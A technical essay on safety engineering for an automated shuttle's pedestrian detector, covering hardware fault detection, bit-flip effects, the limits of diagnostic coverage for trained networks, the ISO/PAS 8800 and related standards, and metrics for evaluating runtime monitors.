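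Six images of 32 by 32 pixels detected 94.7% of the faults, while six ordinary photographs detected about 85%. Running the six test images took 0.35 milliseconds, about 1% of the time between two of the shuttle's frames, and storing them took 467 kilobytes. Ruospo and colleagues describe an earlier method for accelerators that loads thousands of special networks, needs up to 600 megabytes and can run only at boot or reset. Their own 94.7% figure covers only multipliers, simulated from an open-source design. Their method also requires knowing which core handles which pixel, which chipmakers do not always publish.

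Comparing results after the first layer is the most sensitive option, but it requires access to the network's interior. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) surveys methods that compare the final prediction instead. In one, ten or eleven images exposed 90% of faults in the sign and exponent bits of 32-bit numbers, but only 30% of those in the mantissa (the digits). In *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices* (2025), Porsia, Perlo and colleagues tried to make the prediction more sensitive to faults. They optimised an image until a digit-recognition network gave all ten digits practically the same score, so that a slight disturbance would change the prediction. This image revealed 96.0% of the 551 sampled faults in an integer multiplier. An ordinary image of a digit revealed 94.9%, and with a sample of this size, the difference may be due to chance.

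Porsia and colleagues' image shows nothing recognisable, and its "correct" answer is a near-tie between ten digits. It still works as a test because the result is compared with what the healthy network computes, not with what the picture shows. The same holds for realistic images. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a chip that recognises road crossings in camera images and checks itself with 20 stored test cases. The circuit's decisions matched those of a software model on all 639 test images. If the model misses a crossing, a fault-free circuit misses it too, and the two results still match.

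A stored image of the woman in the padded coat would pass in the same way. If engineers labeled the image by hand and required a box around her, the test would fail on every healthy shuttle. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that live frames have no such label, so software must rely on indirect evidence such as a second sensor.

Passing the self-test is evidence that the tested circuits computed correctly during the test. It does not rule out a transient fault that corrupts the next live frame, or a fault in a circuit that the test image does not exercise.

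### Checksums and range checks

Checksums can cover the live frame. To check the weights, the software adds up the stored values, or computes a more complex checksum, and compares the result with one recorded at installation. This detects changes in memory, though a plain sum can miss two changes that cancel out. If the results differ, the system needs a fresh copy of the weights.

A matrix product needs a different check, because its correct result changes with every frame. Take this small example:

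[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. These sums can also be calculated from the original matrices. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 86, the first row adds up to 105 and the check fails. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains how a second sum, weighted by position, locates the error. With weights of 1 and 2, the first row should give 63 but gives 191. The weighted sum is 128 too high and the plain sum is 64 too high. Their ratio is 2, the weight of the second column, so the error is in that column, and subtracting 64 corrects it.

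For large matrices, the shortcut requires far less arithmetic than the product, but it adds memory traffic. *FT-Transformer* measured an average overhead of 10.5% for its version.

The two sums agree exactly for whole numbers, but rounding makes floating-point sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so engineers need a threshold for the difference. Khosla shows that the classical formula for this threshold fails for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, at typical matrix sizes. He therefore measured about 80 million row sums on a healthy GPU and set the threshold to allow one false alarm per million matrix products. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), short of his preset target of 90%, and none of 600 flips in the lowest mantissa bits. He flipped bits in finished products of random matrices, so these are not detection rates for real chip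 defects. Checksums also did poorly on defective hardware in a 2025 study that Khosla cites, failing to flag the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty data-centre machines.

One false alarm per million products may also be too many. If the shuttle's detector needs 100 products per frame at thirty frames a second, a false alarm occurs about every five and a half minutes. The shuttle cannot stop each time, but it could first repeat the product. If the second result differs, the likely cause is a transient fault. If it is identical, the cause could be rounding or a permanent fault, so the shuttle would then have to run a known-answer test.

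Range checks are a cruder method in which the software limits or flags values far outside those recorded for each part of the network in fault-free runs. *FT-Transformer* reports an overhead of 14.3% for its version. These checks work well against bit flips that produce enormous values, but they don't detect wrong values that fall within or near the normal range.

### Which flips do damage

Early fault-injection studies showed that a single flipped bit can ruin a neural network. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) flipped the bits of 19 image classifiers one at a time, and every network had weights in which one flip cut its accuracy by over 90%. But in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023), random flips silently changed the results of detectors and classifiers in only roughly 1 to 3% of cases, almost always when the flip hit a high exponent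 bit.

Recently, Hassan and Rehman also found that flips in the sign and upper exponent bits of their 16-bit format could reduce accuracy by up to 80%, while flips in the lowest mantissa bits they kept had little effect. They leave those low bits unprotected, which helps to reduce the overhead of encoding and decoding by up to 30%.

Whole-number formats limit the damage from a flipped bit, since one flip can shift an 8-bit weight by at most half the format's range. The damage also depends on the layer. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) tested attacks on an 8-bit version of the classifier VGG-11. Attacks on the first or last part of the weights did substantial harm, but attacks on the middle left accuracy almost unchanged. The middle weights are in a layer with about 100 million weights, so a local disturbance has little influence. Normalisation layers, which rescale values by their mean and spread,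 can make a network more fragile because one huge value distorts the scale for all the others. *CREATE* (2026) injected errors into an 8-bit planner and controller for embodied AI and found this distortion severe in the planner but moderate in the controller.

An 8-bit network still needs wider registers for its running sums. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an 8-bit accelerator at the level of individual registers and flipped one random bit per run. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the predicted class. The 32-bit accumulators were the weak point, because they hold larger numbers for longer:

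| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Worst share of accumulator flips that changed the class |
|---|---|---|
| Simple three-layer network, digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

The last two rows describe nearly the same network on the same hardware. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the lower accuracy on photographs, which leaves smaller margins between classes. The coverage a chip needs may therefore depend on the network it runs, and retraining the shuttle's detector could invalidate an earlier analysis.

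These studies tested networks on images rather than in driving. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to a driving simulator and flipped two bits in its network's weights. Randomly chosen flips caused no collisions and hardly more hazards than fault-free runs. When the researchers searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at the worst moment, 85.5% of 400 runs ended in a collision. This search shows what an attacker or very bad luck could do, so the random result is the better guide to the effects of cosmic rays. But that result is only weak reassurance, because the random trials flipped only sign bits, while the search also found harmful exponent bits, and a few hundred runs cannot rule out a collision rate of half a percent.

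### Safe or dangerous?

Most bit flips do not change how the vehicle drives, which makes diagnostic coverage harder to calculate. Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the self-tests detect, so someone must decide whether a flip is dangerous when it lowers the confidence score for a pedestrian from 0.91 to 0.88 but the shuttle still brakes.

Jonckers and colleagues distinguish bit flips that change only a network's output numbers from those that change the class it predicts. When LeNet classified digits, almost 18% of flips in one group of registers changed the output numbers, but a negligible share changed the predicted class. Whether those registers need protection depends almost entirely on whether a change in the output numbers alone counts as a failure.

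Suppose an accelerator block in the shuttle has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT. Faults that change at least one number in the detector's output account for 180 FIT, and 20 of those 180 FIT also change which pedestrians are on the list. A checksum detects 60 of the 180 FIT, including 19 of the 20 FIT that change the list.

| A fault is dangerous if it changes | Dangerous | Detected | Coverage | Single-point fault metric |
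|---|---|---|---|---|
| any output number | 180 FIT | 60 FIT | 33% | 88.0% |
| the list of pedestrians | 20 FIT | 19 FIT | 95% | 99.9% |

The same circuit and checksum miss the ASIL B target under one rule but meet the ASIL D target under the other. Under the second rule, the checksum also raises alarms for 41 FIT of safe faults, each of which might stop the shuttle unnecessarily. *ReaLM* (2025) similarly criticises strict checksums for ignoring how much error a network can tolerate. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) therefore applies checksums only to selected layers of language models.

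*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* counts a fault as dangerous if it makes the detector miss an additional object or report an additional false one. This is a workable compromise for detectors, but it treats an error about a person behind a distant fence the same as one about a person at the kerb. The criterion in ISO 26262 is whether a fault can violate the safety goal, which suggests judging faults by their effect on the shuttle's motion rather than on its list of detected objects. But Zhao and colleagues found that the same corrupted weights can be harmless or cause a crash depending on the traffic, so a rule based on motion requires simulating many scenes, and the results hold only for those scenes.

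Whether a changed output should count as dangerous depends partly on how long the fault lasts. If a transient fault in a multiplier spoils one frame, the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later, so it is reasonable to ask whether the shuttle would have driven differently. A stuck multiplier or an uncorrected weight affects every frame until someone repairs or reloads it. Sooner or later a pedestrian's score will be so close to the detection threshold that a loss of 0.03 removes her from the list. The cautious rule that any changed output is dangerous is therefore easier to justify for lasting faults, even though it lowers the calculated coverage.

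## Why hardware diagnostic coverage does not transfer directly to a trained network

Suppose the shuttle's processor computes perfectly, so that every remaining error comes from what the pedestrian detector learned. Engineers could still use the formula for diagnostic coverage by replacing hardware faults with the detector's errors. Coverage would then be the share of hazardous errors that a monitor catches. But engineers can calculate a chip's coverage before the vehicle is on the road only because of assumptions that hold fairly well for chips, and most of those assumptions fail for the detector.

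### The list of failure modes

A memory cell has few failure modes, and a road-sign detector also appears to have few. Hawkins (2025) examines such a detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* and notes that its failures can leave objects missing, add them in error or put them in the wrong place. These three errors cover most of the ways a list of bounding boxes can be wrong.

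Engineers can assign a single coverage figure to a hardware failure such as a wrong sum, because a lockstep processor catches a wrong sum in one core whether a cosmic ray or a worn transistor caused it. For a missed pedestrian, coverage depends on the cause. A brightness check might catch nearly every miss due to darkness and none due to a padded coat. Engineers would have to split "missed pedestrian" by cause and assign a figure to each. Nobody has a complete list of causes, because one such as the padded coat is added only after someone has thought of it or has watched the detector fail.

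Even a deliberately simple list of features produces many combinations. Hawkins names six that affect sign detection (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage), each with three or four levels, and requires data for every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728. The example's data set has about 52,000 images. If they are evenly spread, that is 30 per combination, or less than one per combination for each of the 43 classes of sign. Pedestrians also vary more than road signs, which are standardised.

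Conventional engineering manages complexity by dividing a system into small units. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) explains that engineers can understand how such units fail, so they can remove the cause or add redundancy. In a trained detector, engineers usually cannot find the unit that handles, for example, coats.

### The same shuttle in July and January

A chip's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as the temperature. But temperature is a single measurable quantity, and engineers have established formulas for its effect on chips. They have no comparable formula for predicting a network's error rate from a description of a street.

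In an invented example, the shuttle meets 10,000 pedestrians a month, and every pedestrian the detector misses is a hazard. The detector misses one in 1,000 pedestrians in ordinary clothes, and the monitor catches 90% of these misses. The detector misses one in 50 pedestrians in padded, hooded coats, and the monitor catches only 20% of these misses.

| | July | January |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in ordinary clothes | 10,000 | 5,000 |
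| Pedestrians in padded, hooded coats | 0 | 5,000 |
| Hazardous misses | 10 | 105 |
| Misses the monitor catches | 9 | 24.5 |
| Share caught | 90% | 23% |
| Misses that remain | 1 | 80.5 |

The detector and the monitor are the same in both months. If a manufacturer measured 90% in July, the figure would be correct then but badly misleading by January. Separate figures for each type of clothing would help, but only for types that somebody has listed, and the manufacturer would also need to know how often each type occurs on the route.

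### Errors that repeat

Random hardware failures affect few vehicles in a fleet at any one time. The example processor had a residual fault rate of 4 FIT, or four faults per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each driving twelve hours a day, accumulates about 4.4 million hours a year and would average one such fault about every 57 years. The problem with the coat, however, is present in all 1,000 shuttles on the first freezing morning.

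Repetition also undermines a common calculation. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, start with a detector that has an average precision of 90.2% and treat this as the chance of a correct detection in each frame. If the system accepts an object that appears in at least two of three frames, the figure rises to 97.3%:

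3 × 0.902² − 2 × 0.902³ = 0.973

As they state, the voting formula requires three independent frames. The shuttle moves only 28 centimetres between frames, and the woman is wearing the same coat in all three. If the detector misses her in one frame because of the coat, it will probably miss her in the next two. If the errors always coincide, voting leaves the figure at 90.2%. The true benefit lies somewhere between zero and the formula's result, and the formula does not show where.

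There is some disagreement about whether a trained network's errors are random. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) classes machine-learned models as inherently stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose using part of the budget for dangerous random failures to cover the AI's errors, because many AI models are statistical models. The network would then be subject to the same kind of limit as the chip it runs on.

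Their proposal has a sound basis, but the randomness is mostly in the scenes, such as who steps off the kerb. A detector with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same picture. Engineers can still speak of a probability of error, provided they define it for a particular route and season as well as for the detector.

Such a small probability is hard to verify. Suppose the shuttle's developers allot 5 of ASIL D's 10 FIT to hazardous errors that the monitor misses, or one error in 200 million hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from driving alone, the fleet would need about 600 million hours without such an error, which would take 1,000 shuttles 137 years at 12 hours a day. Retraining the detector would generally restart the count. Developers would have to combine driving data with other evidence, and the result would depend on how well that evidence represents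 real road conditions.

### No specification of "pedestrian"

Hardware tests depend on a correct answer that someone can calculate, such as the sum of two numbers. For a pedestrian detector, the nearest equivalent is a set of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians.

Putzer and Wozniak, in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, point out that a network has no explicit specification of its requirements. The requirements are implicit in the training data, so developers cannot trace one to a part of the network as they would to a unit of software. The labels in that data can also be wrong, and Hawkins warns that errors become more likely as the labelling team grows and its members' practices diverge. Even careful labellers would disagree about some cases, such as a child in a pram or a reflection in a shop window.

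A reviewer must also decide how closely a predicted box has to match the labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5 and an error at 0.7, although the shuttle would very probably brake in either case. Si and colleagues caution that a high threshold counts acceptable detections as errors, while a low one accepts boxes that are far off.

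The threshold for what counts as an error changes the number of errors, and therefore the share that a monitor catches. Hardware engineers have a similar problem when they decide which bit flips are dangerous, but they can count every departure from the fault-free output. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) attributes the uncertainty to the complexity of the task as well as the model, so a better network would only partly reduce it.

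### Ordinary software has no failure rate either

An engineer could object that the comparison with hardware is unfair because a neural network is software, and ISO 26262 assigns no failure rate or diagnostic coverage to software. The 64-row routine has no FIT value, although it too fails in every shuttle, but only in certain scenes. On this view, developers should treat the detector like any other software and control its errors through the development process.

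According to Putzer and Wozniak, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2018) examined 34 methods that the standard lists for developing software units, 27 of them highly recommended for ASIL D, in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They concluded that most could apply to machine learning and that seven, such as semi-formal notations, needed adaptation. This was more optimistic than the view of Bergmiller, who in 2015 called neural networks unsuitable for drive-by-wire vehicles, mainly because people cannot interpret them.

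The number of applicable methods is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the detector will work. For example, developers can follow one of these methods, initialising variables, throughout the code that runs the detector, and the detector will still miss the woman in the coat, because that code only applies the weights.

The reply is right that a missing failure rate is not new, but developers now release a detector knowing that it makes errors. In conventional software, they correct a known dangerous mistake before release, and the standard's process is meant to leave few unknown ones. In Hawkins' example, the sign detector may miss a stop sign in 5% of frames, whereas a hand-written routine that returned the wrong answer in 5% of calls would not pass review for a safety function.

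Everyone expects a trained network to make errors, so some measure of its error rate is hard to avoid, even with a good development process. The hardware method cannot supply that rate because its assumptions do not hold for a trained network. Si and colleagues conclude that the reliability defined in ISO 26262 cannot describe functions such as pedestrian detection, and propose measuring a "functional reliability" on a validation data set instead.

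### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The main document on learned components in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document instead helps developers build an assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI in their particular vehicle is safe enough.

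The existing standards remain in force. According to Hawkins, developers must still meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, places the AI system and its models within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

Clause 9 covers how to derive safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its input space and any insufficiencies found during operation. Developers then write more specific requirements and must trace each one to its source, which can be a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. For the shuttle, "detect people in hooded winter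 clothing" would trace to a known cause of an insufficiency. If the detector meets a requirement in only part of its input space, such as in dry weather, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. They must also identify requirements that support safety measures during operation, which could include a monitor.

The same clause covers metrics, measurements and thresholds, and an annex lists typical performance metrics. Hawkins' example shows how developers set the actual numbers. They first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of signs they expect over that distance, then consider the frame rate and the braking distance. The detector must therefore find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Another requirement allows a position error of up to 1.2 metres. The developers then combine their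 requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a composite measure of accuracy.

These are the developers' figures for one use case, and the first step, converting a miss rate per mile into a miss rate per sign, depends on how many signs the road has. If the vehicle is allowed to miss one sign per 1,000 miles, it can miss one in 200 where there are 200 signs over that distance, but only one in 2,000 in a town where there are 2,000.

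The risk at a 95% detection rate also depends on how the misses are distributed. At 30 km/h, a vehicle covers 80 metres in 9.6 seconds, or about 288 frames. If the missed 5% are scattered, each sign goes undetected for about 14 frames, which is probably fine because the vehicle still has ample time to stop. But if the requirement refers to the average over all signs, a detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also scores 95%, and a vehicle relying on it would drive through a stop sign it never detects.

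According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 has the same gap as ISO 21448 because it presupposes that someone has already broken down the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component.

Under Clause 10, which covers architectural and development measures, developers must define "sufficient" measures to reduce the risk from the AI's remaining errors and must argue that these measures are effective. ISO's August 2024 draft has an annex of examples, including redundancy, handling of data unlike the training data, uncertainty estimates and monitoring of the environment. The annex is informative, so developers don't have to use any particular measure. A later clause covers technical safety measures during operation. The specification also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a trained monitor needs its own safety requirements and assurance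 argument.

ISO 26262 gives developers targets for diagnosing faults in the processor that runs the network, but ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the manufacturer to decide how many of the network's errors a monitor must catch. Hawkins' sign detector, for example, has a preparatory step that is effectively a monitor. It may reject pictures that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection could trigger a safe state. However, the example's requirements for detection performance and robustness do not set a minimum share of unusable pictures that this step must reject.

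This restraint is understandable, because the share caught can change so much between July and January. A fixed target of 99% without a prescribed set of scenes would encourage manufacturers to test in July. But two manufacturers can both follow the specification and get very different figures, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whose monitor is better.

### Other standards for AI in safety functions

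ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies to all industries and describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions. It sorts AI technology into classes according to how well existing standards fit. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, which could include a very simple model but hardly the shuttle's detector. Because the document is a technical report, it contains no requirements and therefore no mandatory detection rate.

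Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The first will contain requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standard. Its stated scope covers processes, methods and architectures but does not mention numerical targets for detection during operation. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by the German standards body DIN, still lists this part as work in progress. The third part will give examples, and voting and comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

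ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), applies more closely to the shuttle. It gives guidance on the whole automated driving system, from design to monitoring after release. It presents metrics and collision-rate calculations under the heading "example solution", so here too the manufacturer has to choose the figures.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is roughly an assurance argument for the whole product. According to Pavlitska's comparison of standards in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), UL 4600 covers generalisation, efficiency and explainability, while ISO 26262 covers none of the network limitations she considers. UL 4600 does not prescribe a detection rate for monitors. The manufacturer sets its own performance targets and must defend them in the safety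 case.

The German VDE-AR-E 2842-61 comes closest to creating a new category for learned components. Putzer and Wozniak's white paper, which inspired it, treats AI as a third technology beside hardware and software. Developers receive requirements with a "trustworthiness performance level", follow a process template suited to the type of AI, and deliver the trained component with a value for an "uncertainty confidence indicator". Hardware developers similarly receive an ASIL and must deliver metrics that match it.

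The indicator only partly resembles diagnostic coverage, because it reflects the methods, metrics and measures that went into the component, not the share of errors caught on the road. Putzer and Wozniak leave its definition to later papers and give no threshold. They also do not define uncertainty-related failures as a class separate from random and systematic ones.

### Revisions under way

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still being drafted. Comments on a second working draft of its vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. In its *Automotive Standards Update*, the consultancy Omnex expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026, a formal draft standard a year later and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The ballot that opened in October appears to fit this timeline. UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262*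 (2024) had expected a release in 2027 and announced that the new edition would tailor the software part to machine learning. Omnex still counts the validation of machine learning and safety assurance during operation among the gaps the committees need to address.

ISO also plans to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with a series of full International Standards. It first intended to publish a second part as a specification, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* shows that it abandoned this project on 16 March 2026. On 7 October it registered two new projects, and both are still at the registration stage. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for machine learning.

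The committee has also begun a technical report on measurement. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* gives its start date as 2 June 2026. The report could give manufacturers a common way to calculate how many errors a monitor catches, but it could not require them to reach a particular figure.

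## Measures of error detection that can be defined for learned components

Engineers do not have to wait for a standard to calculate how many of a network's errors a monitor catches. The share it catches in time is the error coverage, which can be written as a conditional probability:

error coverage = P(alarm in time | hazardous error)

As with hardware mechanisms, an alarm that comes too late does not count.

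Error coverage means little without a count of false alarms, because a monitor can achieve high coverage simply by raising more alarms. A monitor that raised alarms at random on half of all outputs would have an error coverage of 50%. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the network safe but means it performs badly.

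### A million pedestrians

Suppose a fleet of shuttles meets 1,000,000 pedestrians. The detector makes 1,000 hazardous misses, and the monitor flags 900 of them in time. It also raises an alarm in 2% of the other 999,000 encounters.

| Measure | Definition | Result | Hardware counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error coverage | Share of hazardous errors with an alarm in time | 900/1,000 = 90% | Diagnostic coverage |
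| Residual error rate | Hazardous errors without an alarm, per encounter | 100/1,000,000 = 0.01% | Residual failure rate |
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable outputs with an alarm | 19,980/999,000 = 2% | None among the ISO 26262 metrics |
| Availability | Share of encounters without an alarm | 979,120/1,000,000 = 97.9% | None among the ISO 26262 metrics |

Diagnostic coverage and error coverage have the same form, but diagnostic coverage weights each failure mode by its failure rate, while error coverage weights each kind of scene by how often it occurs on the route.

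The residual rates also differ in units, because hardware engineers count failures per hour and the residual error rate here is per encounter. Converting between them requires a traffic count. If each shuttle meets 10,000 pedestrians in 360 operating hours a month, it has one unflagged hazardous miss a month, or about 2.8 million FIT. The processor in the earlier example had 4 FIT left out of 400. Before monitoring, the detector has ten hazardous misses a month, or 28 million FIT. To reach 5 FIT, its monitor could overlook only one hazardous miss in about 5.6 million. These numbers are invented, but a coverage target of 99% is clearly useful only if errors are already rare.

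False alarms have little effect on the hardware metrics, and IEC 61508 counts unnecessary shutdowns as safe failures. With a learned component, however, most alarms can be false. The monitor in the example raises 20,880 alarms, of which 900 (about 4%) are real. Each shuttle has roughly 200 false alarms a month, or between six and seven a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% for half of all alarms to be real.

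A better detector makes this problem worse. If the detector made only 100 hazardous misses and the monitor still flagged 90% of them, there would be 90 real alarms and about 20,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Anyone responding to the alarms would have less reason to believe them, even though the monitor was no worse than before.

The share of alarms that are correct can be much higher in a test than in service. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) reports an independent test of a monitor for a network that inspects welds in a car parts factory. On 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90 to 100% of those with strong blur or unusual brightness, and 68 to 79% of its alarms were correct. This share will be lower in the factory if degraded images are rarer there than in the test set.

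Another limitation of that test is that an alarm counted as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld. Ferreira and colleagues recommend evaluating monitors on how well they detect wrong predictions. Error coverage likewise refers to hazardous errors, not unusual images.

### Published alternatives

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, divide a classifier's outputs by whether they are correct and whether the confidence exceeds a threshold. An output above the threshold is "certain", and the system uses it. An uncertain output triggers a fallback. They propose two measures:

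remaining error rate = certain but incorrect outputs / all outputs

remaining accuracy rate = certain and correct outputs / all outputs

For the million pedestrians, these are 0.01% and 97.9%. The remaining error rate is the same as the residual error rate, and the two measures add up to availability. Neither measure shows how much of the result is due to the monitor. A detector with no monitor that made only 100 hazardous misses would have the same remaining error rate.

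Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so each method produces a curve rather than a single score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Henne and colleagues could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by accepting a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. In the measures above, that is an error coverage of roughly 83%, with about one in seven correct outputs rejected.

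Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object to an older measure called checker coverage, which treats every output as either a success or a failure. A pedestrian detector may find three people out of four, and missing someone on the pavement is usually less serious than missing someone in the road. They therefore give each output a safety score S and a mission score M, which reflect what happens to the vehicle afterwards. They average the differences over a test set:

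safety gain = average of [S(network with monitor) − S(network alone)]

residual hazard = average of [S(perfect network) − S(network with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [M(network alone) − M(network with monitor)]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, S is 0 for an unflagged error, M is 0 for a false alarm, and both are otherwise 1. For the million pedestrians, this gives a safety gain of 0.0009, a residual hazard of 0.0001 and an availability cost of about 0.02. Dividing the safety gain by 0.001, the share of hazardous errors, again gives the error coverage of 90%.

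More realistic scores can change the verdict on a monitor completely. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency braking system and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or if a box appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

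| What the scores reflect | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged image by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and seemed to cause little disruption. However, it prevented only half of the collisions, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Much of the difference in disruption comes from a simulation rule that keeps the car stopped after any alarm, so one false alarm early in a run eliminates all the remaining driving time. A real shuttle could start again. Even so, the false-alarm rate per image is a poor indicator of how often a vehicle stops.

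The same is true of missed detections. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong prediction does not directly cause a hazard in a system designed without single points of failure, but that persistent errors raise the risk. The encounter is a reasonable unit for the shuttle. A miss would be hazardous only if it lasted long enough to delay braking past the last safe moment, so the monitor would have to respond before then.

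Error coverage does not account for the danger that a false alarm can create. In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a drone looks for an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects a safe site, the drone may have to land somewhere worse, so the monitor's safety gain was sometimes negative. An unnecessary stop on a level crossing would have a similar effect for the shuttle.

Other researchers have since adopted these measures. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to a monitor of driving perception. But the scores have to come from a hazard analysis of each vehicle, so two manufacturers' safety gains may not be comparable.

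### Another meaning of "coverage"

In research on networks that may decline to answer, "coverage" means the share of outputs that the system keeps. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, uses the word in this sense. His detector gives each output an anomaly score, and the system rejects outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. For each threshold, he calculates:

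coverage = outputs kept / all outputs

risk = 1 − performance on the outputs kept

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Coverage in Henriksson's sense is easy to confuse with error coverage, but a stricter monitor lowers the former and raises the latter. The monitor in the pedestrian example has a coverage of 97.9% in his sense, although it catches only 90% of the hazardous misses. The risk among the outputs it keeps is 100/979,120, or about 0.01%.

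Henriksson shows how an engineer could use the curve to check a requirement. His network assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car, and he measures its performance by intersection over union. A requirement of 95% overlap allows a risk of 0.05. The network fails this requirement when the system keeps all pixels but meets it when the system keeps only 62% of them. No threshold is strict enough to meet a requirement of 98%, so developers would have to improve the network, restrict the operational design domain or change the requirement.

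Unlike a single coverage figure, the curve shows how much coverage the system loses to reach a low error rate. However, it does not show which 38% of the pixels the system gives up. Losing pixels in the sky would hardly matter, but losing those at the kerb could force the shuttle to stop. Henriksson's curve also comes from the network's training images, so results on new streets would probably be worse.

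### How many errors a test needs

In the pedestrian example, the monitor flagged 900 of 1,000 hazardous misses. If those misses were independent, the 95% margin of error on its coverage is about two percentage points. Showing a high coverage with few errors is harder. A monitor with a true coverage of 99% catches n independent errors in a row with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299. An engineer who wants to show at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence therefore needs 299 independent hazardous errors, and the monitor must catch them all. The general formula is:

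n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(coverage)

Showing 90% coverage takes 29 errors, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If the monitor misses one error, the number required for 99% rises from 299 to 473. Even a monitor with a true coverage of 99.9% would miss at least one of the 299 errors, and so fail the test, about a quarter of the time.

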